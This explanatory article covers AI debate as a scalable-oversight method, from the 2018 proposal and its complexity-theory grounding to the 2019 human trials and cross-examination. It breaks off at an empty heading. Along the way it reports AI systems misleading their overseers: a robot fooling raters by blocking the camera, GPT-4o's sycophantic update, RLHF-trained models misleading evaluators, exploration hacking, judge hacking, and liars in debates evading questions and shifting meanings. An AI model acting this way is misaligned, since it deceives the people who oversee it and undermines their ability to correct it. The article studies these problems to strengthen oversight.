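# Does cross-examination in AI debate make lying costlier than telling the truth?

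## What is AI debate, and what does it assume about lying?

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI debaters argue in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and training rewards the debater that the judge favours. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Language models were still too weak to try it out then, according to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*. The proposal assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination to stop a liar from changing the story halfway through. It lets a debater question a saved copy of its opponent that has no knowledge of what happened later in the debate.

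### The problem with training on approval

Developers steer language models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such approval "a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour", because human error and bias limit it. This training rewards whatever looks right to the rater. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers solved this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help raters judge depth.

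Something similar happened in a widely used product in April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's model GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company blamed a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

It is less clear how far ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead their raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long stories and gave human evaluators three minutes to check each answer. In one version of the experiment, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% after training, while the model's accuracy barely changed. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code.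 They reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the model supplying the reward was never shown the stories, and that the model being trained saw them cut so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. When they fixed these faults and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the original settings and did not repeat the human study, but the original numbers are now weak evidence. The critics do accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

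The researchers could fix the robot problem with white lines because they could see what had gone wrong. People supervising a system that outperforms them may not be able to see this. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that people may be unable to judge even the system's own justification of what it did. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and report only the most surprising one, and an expert who read the finished paper would have trouble noticing. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of giving accurate feedback on work you cannot fully evaluate.

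### The game

Irving's starting point, explained in Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), is that people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced, much as a poor gymnast can recognise a graceful flip. Sometimes a bad answer looks good because its flaw is hidden, but people would recognise the flaw if someone pointed it out. Sometimes the alleged flaw is itself hard to assess, and people need to hear the reply to it as well. Debate turns this series of replies into a game:

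1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser forfeits, which makes the game zero-sum.

The debaters learn by self-play, in which one model plays both sides and improves from its wins and losses. Both sides are therefore equally strong, and the opposition gets harder as the model gets better. This approach was based on Go. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that no human player can tell the program AlphaZero which move to make, but it is easy to verify who has won a finished game, and that was enough to train the program to a superhuman level. Since people cannot read as many debates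 as training requires, Irving planned to train another model to predict human verdicts and do most of the judging.

Debate is therefore mainly a way to produce a training signal. After training, a user can accept the model's opening answer without a debate, trusting that a well-trained debater opens with an answer it can defend. The user can also have the model play out many debates on the question, or judge a few in person.

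Unlike those of a courtroom or a debating society, the rules of AI debate do not assign positions. Each debater chooses its answer, and if both choose the same one, the judge decides between their supporting arguments. Many experiments do instruct one debater to lie, but they do this to test whether honesty wins. The reward still goes to whichever debater persuades the judge, so judge hacking (winning by exploiting the judge's errors) remains possible.

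### How one line of argument can stand for many

Irving, Christiano and Amodei illustrated the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A person who heard only Alice's answer might be satisfied with it and never think of Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

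The possible statements in a debate form a tree, with each statement branching into all the possible replies to it. No judge could read the whole tree, and the debate follows a single path through it. The path is informative because the debaters choose it, and each has every reason to choose well. Alice would have raised a better objection to Bali than the passport if she had one, so she in effect concedes that her other objections are no stronger. If the passport objection fails, the judge can disregard the rest without hearing them. Similarly, Bob could have named any place on earth, and he presumably picked Bali because it made Alaska look worst.

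All of this assumes that the debaters can find the best move. Irving's own counterexample is a debate about whether black swans exist, in a world with exactly one. Alice says there are none. Bob can win by pointing to the swan, but if he is too weak a debater to find it, Alice wins with a false claim, and the judge can't tell her win from an honest one.

### The central claim and what should follow from it

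The proposal's central claim is that in the debate game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) treats this as the method's fundamental assumption and specifies that a debater lies only if it believes that what it defends is false. A debater who defends a falsehood in good faith is therefore mistaken rather than lying, and an honest debater is one who defends what it believes is true. The proposers regarded it as an empirical question whether their claim holds in a particular setting, with particular judges and questions, and their own experiment was a toy one with images of handwritten digits.

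If the claim is true, they hoped for three consequences. One is that honesty wins at equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a symmetric zero-sum game, each side wins half the time at equilibrium. If one debater's equilibrium strategy were to lie, and lies are easier to refute than to defend, the opponent could win more than half the time by switching to refuting them, so the two strategies would not be an equilibrium. Li and colleagues want honesty to meet the stronger condition of being a dominant strategy, one that serves a debater well whatever the other side does. They argue that training for this is more stable in practice.

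Proponents of debate also hope that training can find such an equilibrium. Irving, Christiano and Amodei worried about a cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies because they get no practice, until one goes back to lying and wins. Buhl and colleagues add the danger of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training cannot reinforce them. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that earlier theoretical work showed that a winning honest strategy exists but largely ignored whether debaters could learn it. In their model, debaters must infer from the verdicts how the judge decides. They construct cases in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Wrong verdicts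 can also greatly increase the number of mistakes. In some of their examples, a learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but *k* corrupted verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to *d* times *k*. In ordinary online learning, *k* corrupted labels add only slightly more than *k* mistakes. These are worst cases, and it is unclear how closely language models resemble them.

The remaining hope is that debate won't make systems much less capable, since developers would be unlikely to adopt it if it did. Looking for counterarguments may well be good training for reasoning in general. Irving was less confident about knowledge that does not come in the form of an argument, such as a forecaster's sense that it will rain tomorrow. Even the average height of the world's population is awkward to debate. If the debaters may only split the population in half and argue about one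 of the halves, they need about 33 rounds to get down to a single person. Irving suggested picking a person at random and scoring the claimed average by its squared distance from that person's height, but there is no similarly simple solution for the forecaster.

### Three things "costlier" can mean

To say that lying is harder, or costlier, than telling the truth can mean three different things.

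The cost of lying may be the **chance of losing**. If honest opponents defeat a particular lie in 80 debates out of 100, a debater who tells it has an 80% chance of losing. Experiments usually measure this chance, which depends on the judge as much as on the debaters.

The cost may be **computation**, the work needed to find what to say. Computer scientists measure this work by how fast it grows with the size *n* of the problem. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Theorists treat polynomial time as a rough stand-in for what is feasible. For *n* = 100, *n*² is 10,000, whereas 2ⁿ has 31 digits. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, finding values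 for a hundred true-or-false variables that satisfy a long list of logical conditions may require searching through up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, but checking values that someone supplies is quick. A judge who hears a single system and checks its evidence can therefore settle questions in NP. With two ideal debaters, the judge can settle questions in PSPACE, a class that is probably much larger. However, the gap between solving and checking does not always favour the honest side, because a lie that takes little work to compose may take a great deal to refute.

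Finally, lying may be harder than telling the truth because of a debater's **commitments**, the statements it has made and must keep consistent with one another and with whatever the judge can look up. True statements never contradict each other, so an honest debater who makes no errors stays consistent without extra effort. Irving described a debate about whether quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem in NP. A debater who falsely says they can will be asked which algorithm does it, and must either evade the question, which looks bad, or invent an algorithm. The opponent can then press for details until the invented algorithm depends on a piece of algebra that the judge can check.

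Cross-examination makes it harder for debaters to back out of earlier statements. It also makes a liar more likely to lose if the opponent has enough computation to find a contradiction in those statements.

### Defending a truth as well as exposing a lie

The central claim of debate is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Debate also requires defending a truth to compare favourably with attacking it, which the central claim doesn't guarantee. Suppose Alice presents a correct proof several thousand pages long, and Bob says in one sentence that it contains a mistake. If Alice had to respond by justifying every line, an honest defence would be impractically long, even if the game reliably exposed false proofs. Irving, Christiano and Amodei dealt with this by requiring the critic to say where the first mistake is. Bob must then choose one lemma to dispute, and cannot switch to another after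 Alice defends it.

In debate theory, completeness means that an honest defender of a true claim can win whatever the attacker does, and soundness means that an honest attacker can defeat a false claim whatever its defender does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define both using two probabilities, *c* above one half and *s* below it. The judge must accept a true claim with probability at least *c* and a false claim with probability at most *s*. Any constant gap between *c* and *s* is enough, because one can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict.

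These definitions represent human judgement as an oracle, a source that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. A query from the judge represents asking a real person, so the number of the judge's queries measures how much human labour the method needs. A query from a debater represents the model predicting what a person would say, which requires no human labour.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also limit the honest debater's computing time but not the dishonest debater's, and they present the result as a precise version of the idea that telling the truth should be easier than lying. The 2018 theory gave the honest debater unlimited computing time, so its guarantees concerned the chance of losing and left open whether any real system could do the computation that the honest side requires.

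## Why does theory say a short debate can expose a lie in a huge argument?

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, studied what debate could achieve in principle by replacing the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time. They worked out which yes-or-no questions this program could settle if both debaters always made the best possible move. The program could settle a very large class of questions, including some whose full justification would be far too long for anyone to read. This works because the debaters can repeatedly cut a disputed argument in half and keep the half that contains the lie, until only one small step remains for the judge to check.

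### From a single answer to many rounds

A judge working alone can settle the questions in P, and a judge who checks one system's answer can settle those in NP. Irving and colleagues compare the first case to supervised learning, in which a model learns from answers that people know how to produce, and the second to reinforcement learning, in which people need only recognise good output. An NP question has the form "is there an *x* that the judge accepts?"

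For some questions, no single answer gives the judge enough to check. In the holiday example, naming Alaska does not prove that every other place is worse. If Bob can reply with a destination of his own, the judge only has to compare two places. The question then has the form "there is an *x* such that for all *y*, the judge ranks *x* at least as high as *y*".

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. Debates with a fixed number of statements correspond to the levels of the polynomial hierarchy, which starts with P and NP. If the number of statements may grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The computer can erase and reuse its memory, so it may run for an exponential number of steps. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on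 the number of turns, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps, as long as the process can be described briefly at any one moment.

Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play, over polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. The proof takes only a few lines because it relies on an older result that any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a formula in which "there is" and "for all" alternate. Such a formula is already a game in which two players take turns setting the variables. Suppose *x* and *y* can each be true or false, and Alice wants them to differ while Bob wants them to match. If Alice sets *x* first, Bob copies her choice and wins. If Bob goes first, Alice picks the opposite and wins.

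In the proof, Alice chooses the values that follow each "there is" in the formula, and Bob chooses those that follow each "for all". The judge puts the chosen values into the final condition, and Alice wins if it holds. If the correct answer to the original question is yes, the formula is true, so Alice has a winning choice at every turn, whatever Bob does; if the correct answer is no, Bob can always stop her. When both play optimally, the judge can therefore learn the correct answer by evaluating a single condition.

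Most of this theory long predates its use in AI. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer described an imaginary computer that can split its work into branches in two ways. At an "existential" split it accepts if at least one branch accepts, and at a "universal" split it accepts only if all of them do. They proved that this machine can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial space. In a debate, Alice picks the branch at each existential split and Bob picks it at each universal one, so the judge follows only one path.

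### Halving a false total

Irving and colleagues illustrated the theorem by counting primes, the whole numbers above 1 that only 1 and themselves divide. There are six primes up to 16, namely 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice says there are seven. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to seven. The lower half really contains four primes and the upper half two. If both of Alice's numbers were right, they would add up to six, so at least one must be wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong number, Alice has to split that number in turn, and the game might continue like this:

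| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 + 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 | 15 |

After four halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge checks that one number, finds that 15 is 3 times 5, and declares Bob the winner. However Alice had split her totals, she would have ended on a false claim about a single number. If she had truthfully said six, she could have given a correct count for every half, and Bob would have had no false claim to point to.

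Each round halves the range, so a range of 2ⁿ numbers takes *n* rounds. For the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, more than 10³⁰ of them, the debate takes 100 rounds. The judge does about a hundred additions and tests one number for primality, which a computer can do quickly even for a 31-digit number. The best method that Irving and colleagues knew of for counting the primes directly takes roughly 2 to the power *n*/2 steps, or about 10¹⁵ for this range.

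If Alice lies in this game and Bob plays perfectly, she always loses. But the game reduces only the judge's work. To know that Alice's figure for the upper half is false, Bob needs to know how many primes that half contains, and in the first round that is almost as hard as the original question. If Bob could only guess, Alice could put her whole error into one half each time, and he would have to guess the right half in every round. His chance of catching the lie would be 1 in 16 in the small example and 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ in the large one.

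### Arguments that seem to have no halves

Many arguments are long chains in which each step depends on the one before, so they don't split into parts as naturally as counting does. The same method works for these if Alice states what the argument has established by the halfway point. Suppose she claims that a computer program ends with certain contents in its memory. She also states what the memory contained halfway through the run. If her claim about the end is wrong, then either the first half of the run does not lead to her midpoint, or the second half does not lead from her midpoint to her ending. Bob picks a half that is wrong, Alice states a new midpoint within that half, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step.

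This is another way to see why debate reaches PSPACE. A memory of *m* bits has only 2ᵐ possible states. A program that eventually stops never returns to an earlier state, because it would then loop forever, so it runs for at most about 2ᵐ steps. Narrowing such a run down to one step takes about *m* halvings. A program with 1,000 bits of memory might run for longer than the lifetime of the universe, but the debate would need only about 1,000 rounds.

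In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little of a debate the judge has to read. They treat the judge's decision as a network of gates, simple operations that each turn two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice and three bits of what Alice wrote: the disputed gate's output and its two inputs. For a network of *s* gates this comes to log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million gates. They conclude that a million-bit input requires only around 20 queries however complex the problem is. By their formula, complexity does matter somewhat, since a judge whose decision took a trillion gates would have to read 43 bits, but that is still very little.

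Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this method cross-examination, although nobody questions a saved copy of a debater. The debaters must have unlimited computing power and know the judge's network gate by gate, and both requirements are hard to meet in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list judges whose workings are hidden, such as large language models, among their open problems.

### Catching a liar with random questions

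A judge can reach PSPACE even without a second debater. In what theorists call an interactive proof, the judge questions one powerful but untrusted system, the prover, and picks some of the questions at random. A small example shows why this is hard to cheat. If *x* and *y* can each be true or false, there are four combinations, and "*x* or *y*" is true in three of them. Suppose the prover claims it is true in all four. The judge could simply go through the combinations, but with 100 variables there would be 2¹⁰⁰ of them, so it uses algebra:

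1. The judge writes true as 1 and false as 0, and replaces "*x* or *y*" with *x* + *y* − *xy*, which gives the right value for all four combinations.
2. The judge asks the prover to add up this expression over both values of *y* and give the result as a formula in *x*. The correct formula is *x* + 1. It gives 1 when *x* is 0 and 2 when *x* is 1, for a total of three.
3. The lying prover needs a total of four, so it has to give another formula, such as 2*x* + 1.
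4. The judge picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 57, and puts it in place of *x*. The prover's formula gives 115. The judge works out the original expression for *x* = 57 with both values of *y*, gets 57 + 1 = 58, and knows that the prover lied.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the lie would have gone undetected for at most one of the 101 possible numbers. With more variables, the prover has to defend its value for *x* = 57 by repeating the procedure with the next variable. At the end, the judge evaluates the original expression once, with random numbers in place of all the variables.

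According to the course notes *Lecture Notes 22*, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan found a proof of this kind for counting problems on 13 December 1989, and Adi Shamir extended it to all of PSPACE on 26 December. Theorists write the result as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the set of problems that interactive proofs can settle. In *Lecture 14*, Barrington and Maciel (2000) present the proof as a randomised version of the halving game. They point out that a Bob who asks random questions in polynomial time has the same power here as a Bob who always finds the best move.

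This looks like a strong argument against debate, because a judge who can expose a lying prover with random questions does not need an equally powerful opponent who wants to win.

### Why human judgement needs a second debater

The difficulty is in the judge's last step. The judge could work out "*x* or *y*" for *x* = 57 because it had the expression, but nobody has such an expression for human judgement. A person can say whether a contract is fair if a certain clause applies, and whether it is fair if the clause doesn't apply, but it makes no sense to ask how fair the contract is when the clause applies "57 times true".

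A result relativises if it still holds when the judge and the provers can all query the same oracle. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), for example, the oracle represents human judgement, and the program that queries it represents a plan in ordinary language. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Fortnow recalls in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that the result surprised theorists, partly because he and Michael Sipser had constructed an oracle a few years earlier that seemed to show that interactive proofs were weak. Chang, Chor and colleagues proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (1992) that IP and PSPACE differ for almost all oracles, not just that one.

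The debate theorem does relativise, meaning that it still holds when the judge can consult an oracle, in this case a person. If the final condition includes a question to that person, Alice and Bob still choose their values in turn, and the judge still substitutes the values into the condition and asks the question. The halving game can also end with such a question instead of a test for primality. Neither proof depends on how the oracle arrives at its answer.

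Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses, including one bad clause that makes the whole contract unacceptable. People can judge any individual clause. An AI system says all the clauses are fine. If the judge has people check 100 clauses at random, they have a 1% chance of finding the bad one. If the opponent, Bob, knows where it is, he can point to it, and people then need to check only that clause.

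Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no single-prover method can work for every computation that uses an oracle. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) accept this in *How to Avoid Debate*, but object that debate needs two equally capable systems with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. They therefore looked for special cases in which one prover is enough, such as a computation whose result stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. For example, if the verdict on the contract could change only when at least 5% of the clauses were bad, 100 random checks would miss all of the bad clauses only about 0.6% of the time. Chen and colleagues argue that decisions based on human judgement ought to be robust in this way, since people make mistakes, and that asking several people and taking the majority answer can often make them so.

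The other case is an oracle with a strong algebraic structure, such as a database encoded as a polynomial. The judge then needs only one query, but the guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power. These results weaken the case for debate where evidence is plentiful and no single piece decides the matter, but they do not help with a long argument that fails because of one false step.

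### Games with a referee

Debate also descends from refereed games, which Uriel Feige, Adi Shamir and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced. In these games a judge exchanges private messages with two competing provers, one arguing for yes and the other for no. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, suggested using them to check work done by two competing cloud-computing companies. The customer gets the right answer with high probability if at least one company is reliable. Refereed games assume that at least one prover is reliable, whereas AI debate is supposed to produce an honest debater through training.

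Feige and Joe Kilian showed that one round of such a game can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, the judge can settle everything in EXP, the problems a computer can solve in exponential time. The additional power comes from secrecy, since the class is PSPACE again if the judge cannot hide anything from the provers, according to the *Class Description* of refereed games. The 2018 version of debate has no such secrecy, because both debaters hear everything. Cross-examination also limits what a debater knows, and it raises the theoretical limit to NEXP. However, *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* explains that the proof for EXP relies on the same algebra as IP = PSPACE. Secrecy may therefore not help as much with a human judge.

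### How far the analogy holds

Irving and colleagues described their complexity results as "analogies only" and did not expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They wanted to show that supervision by a weak judge need not limit what an AI system can be trained to do. In the theorem, the theorist can choose a suitable judge for each problem, but real debates have to use human judges.

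Perfect play does not correct for biases people may have. In later online comments, Irving described debate as a fast way to evaluate a computation too large to carry out in full. In the full computation, a person would judge the end point of every branch of the argument. If people make systematic errors in those judgments, the full computation gives a wrong answer, and debate only reaches that same answer faster.

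People also may not be able to check the small step that a debate ends on. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who has never studied category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. The debaters agree on three statements about objects called functors and dispute whether a fourth follows. The judge might be able to check the logic without understanding the terms, but a debater might also slip in a step that only looks logical.

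The prime-counting game also differs from many real arguments because a single false half decides it, while those arguments combine several pieces of weak evidence. A historian's conclusion, for example, may hold even without one of its supporting documents. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters should state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if its defender has overstated it. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

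A polynomial number of rounds may be far more than a person will sit through, so some questions will be too hard to settle in the time available. Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that a question is one of these. If Alice claims that nobody can decide a certain game within 100 moves, she and Bob can play it, with Alice trying to delay and Bob trying to win quickly. If Bob has not won after 100 moves, Alice has successfully defended her claim. The judge must not reward such claims too readily, or the debaters will learn to say that nothing can be known.

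The most demanding assumption is that Bob can find the false half. In the theorem, he can because he has unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limits, so Bob's success depends on whether he can see what Alice sees. Irving and colleagues warned that if Alice is much stronger, she may tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Self-play makes the two equally strong, and Irving and colleagues also proposed letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works. They expected this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover but not necessarily to refute, since Bob might know that Alice does not believe her own claim and still be unable to show the judge where it goes wrong. Irving later wrote that any such method needs some guarantee that Bob knows what Alice knows.

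Halving can fail even with unlimited computing power if the process being debated is random. Suppose the debaters have to give the judge a typical result of tossing a coin 1,000 times, and Alice reports 1,000 heads. Bob can narrow the dispute to any single toss, but heads is a plausible result for each one, so he can't point to a false step even though the whole sequence is extremely unlikely. Similarly, in a simulation of the weather or the economy, Alice could choose the random disturbances so that they add up to the outcome she wants.

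The theorem still holds if the question includes a fixed list of random numbers, so that every step has only one correct outcome. Irving and colleagues doubted that real systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially for chaotic processes, in which a tiny early change alters everything that follows. In the coin example, Bob could instead point to the share of heads, which should be close to one half, but Irving and colleagues did not think a number that exposes the lie always exists. Bob could also present a second simulation that is just as plausible as Alice's and leads to a different decision. But a dishonest Bob could do the same to discredit an honest simulation, a problem Irving and colleagues left unsolved.

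## What does cross-examination add?

In the prime-counting game, "there are seven primes up to 16" means the same thing in every round. A claim in ordinary language is less precise, and a liar can change its meaning during the debate. A team at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019 when it tested debate with people in place of AI systems. The team responded by adding cross-examination, which makes a debater explain a statement without knowing how the opponent will use the explanation.

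### How liars escaped in the 2019 debates

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe these debates in *Writeup* (2020). They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One puzzle is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one. In theory, honesty has a systematic advantage, and the team wanted to see one in practice. Their goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

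In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. The judges were online workers, who tended to rush. But even smart and motivated judges, who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, did not reliably find the right answer.

The honest debaters often couldn't keep the discussion on the flaw. One of them asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. To avoid answering, the liar pretended not to know what "varying" meant and asked another question. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections a debater had answered. Some liars also made claims that were each true but used them to frame the problem misleadingly.

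The team then divided the debate into rounds. Each debater supported its position with two to four sub-claims, in no more than 250 characters, and objected to parts of the other side's argument. Each later round dealt with one disputed objection, until the judge had to decide a single narrow point. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. These rules made it harder for the dishonest debater to change the subject, but did not stop it from redefining its words.

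Suppose an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a full tub, and the air escapes. The liar argues that the iceberg now sits lower in the water, so its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, and therefore the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air inside it:

| What "the iceberg" means | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water spill over? |
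|---|---|---|
| Only the ice | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The ice and the air | No | Yes |

The liar says they meant only the ice when the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, and the ice and the air when the honest debater denies that the water would spill over. Each reply is correct by itself, and a judge who concentrates on the final round sees only one of them. The honest debater can point out the switch, but this did not work reliably, because they have to do it in very few words to a judge who already finds the physics confusing. The judge can't simply punish vague language, because honest debaters also have to be vague when they have so little space.

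In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes recalled wanting debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need. This was hopeless, since nobody can prepare for every question an opponent might ask. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested putting such questions to a version of the debater without the knowledge it gained later.

### Questioning a saved copy

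Cross-examination works as follows:

1. Each time a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater as it is at that moment.
2. The opponent picks an earlier statement and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
3. The copy that made the statement answers, also in at most 200 characters. It knows nothing of what came later.
4. The opponent can put the same question to several fresh copies, for example ten.
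5. The opponent can quote one of these exchanges to the judge in place of an argument. The judge doesn't have to read the others.

A saved copy of a language model requires no special technology. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that one can query the same model after removing the later messages from its input.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and the air or only to the ice. The copy can't tell which step the honest debater plans to attack, so it can't pick the more convenient meaning. If it says "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the claim that the water must spill over. If it says "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater quotes the contradiction.

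A liar can also evade the question, for example by objecting to how it is framed. Barnes and colleagues hope this won't help much, because a liar needs specific claims to make an argument. If a copy of the debater declined to say whether it accepted a claim, the opponent can quote that answer as soon as the debater relies on the claim.

The honest debater needs to know which answer the copies usually give before deciding what to attack. For a single ambiguous word, it can ask. A larger argument may contain too many ambiguities to ask about, in which case the honest debater has to predict the answers. Barnes and colleagues assume that it can, because both debaters are copies of one model. A reader objected that two copies working on different sides of a question might each know only their own side well. In the interview with Filan, Barnes suggested letting the debaters share their internal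 activations too.

The team reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but gave no success rate to compare with the 90% target.

### Computations too large to read

Cross-examination also extends what debate can settle in theory. In the halving game for computer programs, Alice states what the program's memory contained halfway through the run. She can do this if the memory holds 1,000 bits, but if it holds 2¹⁰⁰ bits, she can only describe its contents, and many states may fit her description.

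This does little harm in the first round. Bob works out what the midpoint should be, given how the program starts, and what it would have to be to produce Alice's ending. These two states differ in at least one bit, so he asks Alice for that bit, and her answer tells him which half to challenge. In later rounds, however, Alice has only described the states at the beginning and end of the disputed stretch. Exponentially many midpoints may fit some reading of the beginning, and exponentially many may fit some reading of the end. Even if none fits both, Bob can't rule out that many one question at a time.

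With cross-examination, Bob can ask copies of Alice saved at the start of the debate for any bit at any moment of the run. A copy has no information about the dispute, so its usual answer depends only on the question. Together, these usual answers form a complete record of the run, although nobody writes it down. If Alice's result is false, the record contains a false step. Bob can predict the answers, so he can steer the debate to that step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If Alice then changes one of those bits to make the step look right, Bob asks several of the copies for that bit and quotes the contradiction.

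Barnes and colleagues conclude that cross-examination raises the theoretical limit of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. It includes all of PSPACE and is probably much larger.

One reader found the original proof hard to follow because it used non-standard terms. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later defined cross-examination formally and showed that it also reduces the judge's work when the debaters have limited computing time. In their basic protocol, the judge's work grows with the amount of memory the computation uses. With cross-examination, it grows only with the length of a question to a person and the logarithm of the running time. The judge reads only the step that Bob disputes, as with the network of gates.

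They also used cross-examination to stop Alice from choosing the outcomes of random steps such as coin tosses. Each debater asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters then add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Neither copy knows the other's number, so the result is random as long as at least one of the numbers is. Alice only states how likely heads is, and the result determines how the coin lands. At each step Bob can accept her probability or, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes, abort and ask the judge to check it.

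### Two suspects in separate rooms

Police question suspects separately so that they can't coordinate their answers. In complexity theory, MIP is the class of problems that a judge can settle by questioning several provers who may agree on a story beforehand but can't confer once questioning begins. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1990 that MIP equals NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time.

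Suppose a short computer program describes a map with 2¹⁰⁰ countries, and Alice says that three colours are enough to give every pair of neighbours different colours. In an ordinary debate, Bob could ask for the colours of two neighbouring countries, but Alice would hear both questions and name two different colours. If one copy of Alice hears only about the first country and another copy only about the second, both have to follow a colouring fixed in advance. If three colours are not enough, any such colouring gives some pair of neighbours the same colour. If the judge questions two separate provers instead of two copies, it must also sometimes ask both about the same country, since otherwise one could always say red and the other always blue.

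Without Bob, the judge would have to find the clash by chance, and there might be only one on the whole map. The proof that MIP equals NEXP solves this problem with algebra of the kind used to prove IP = PSPACE, which does not work for human judgement. In a debate Bob finds the clash, so the judge doesn't need the algebra. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem about cross-examination therefore still holds when some steps of the computation are questions to a person.

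It is less clear what membership in a larger complexity class implies for real systems. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) ranks debate with cross-examination above plain debate on this measure. In the comments, one reader argued that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, so proofs about optimal play on such problems do not apply to anything people could train. Another replied that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with problem size and are a poor guide to any particular case. A person can solve a small instance of a problem that is hard in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P. Barnes acknowledged to Filan that the proof unreasonably assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

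### What commitment was worth in the digit experiment

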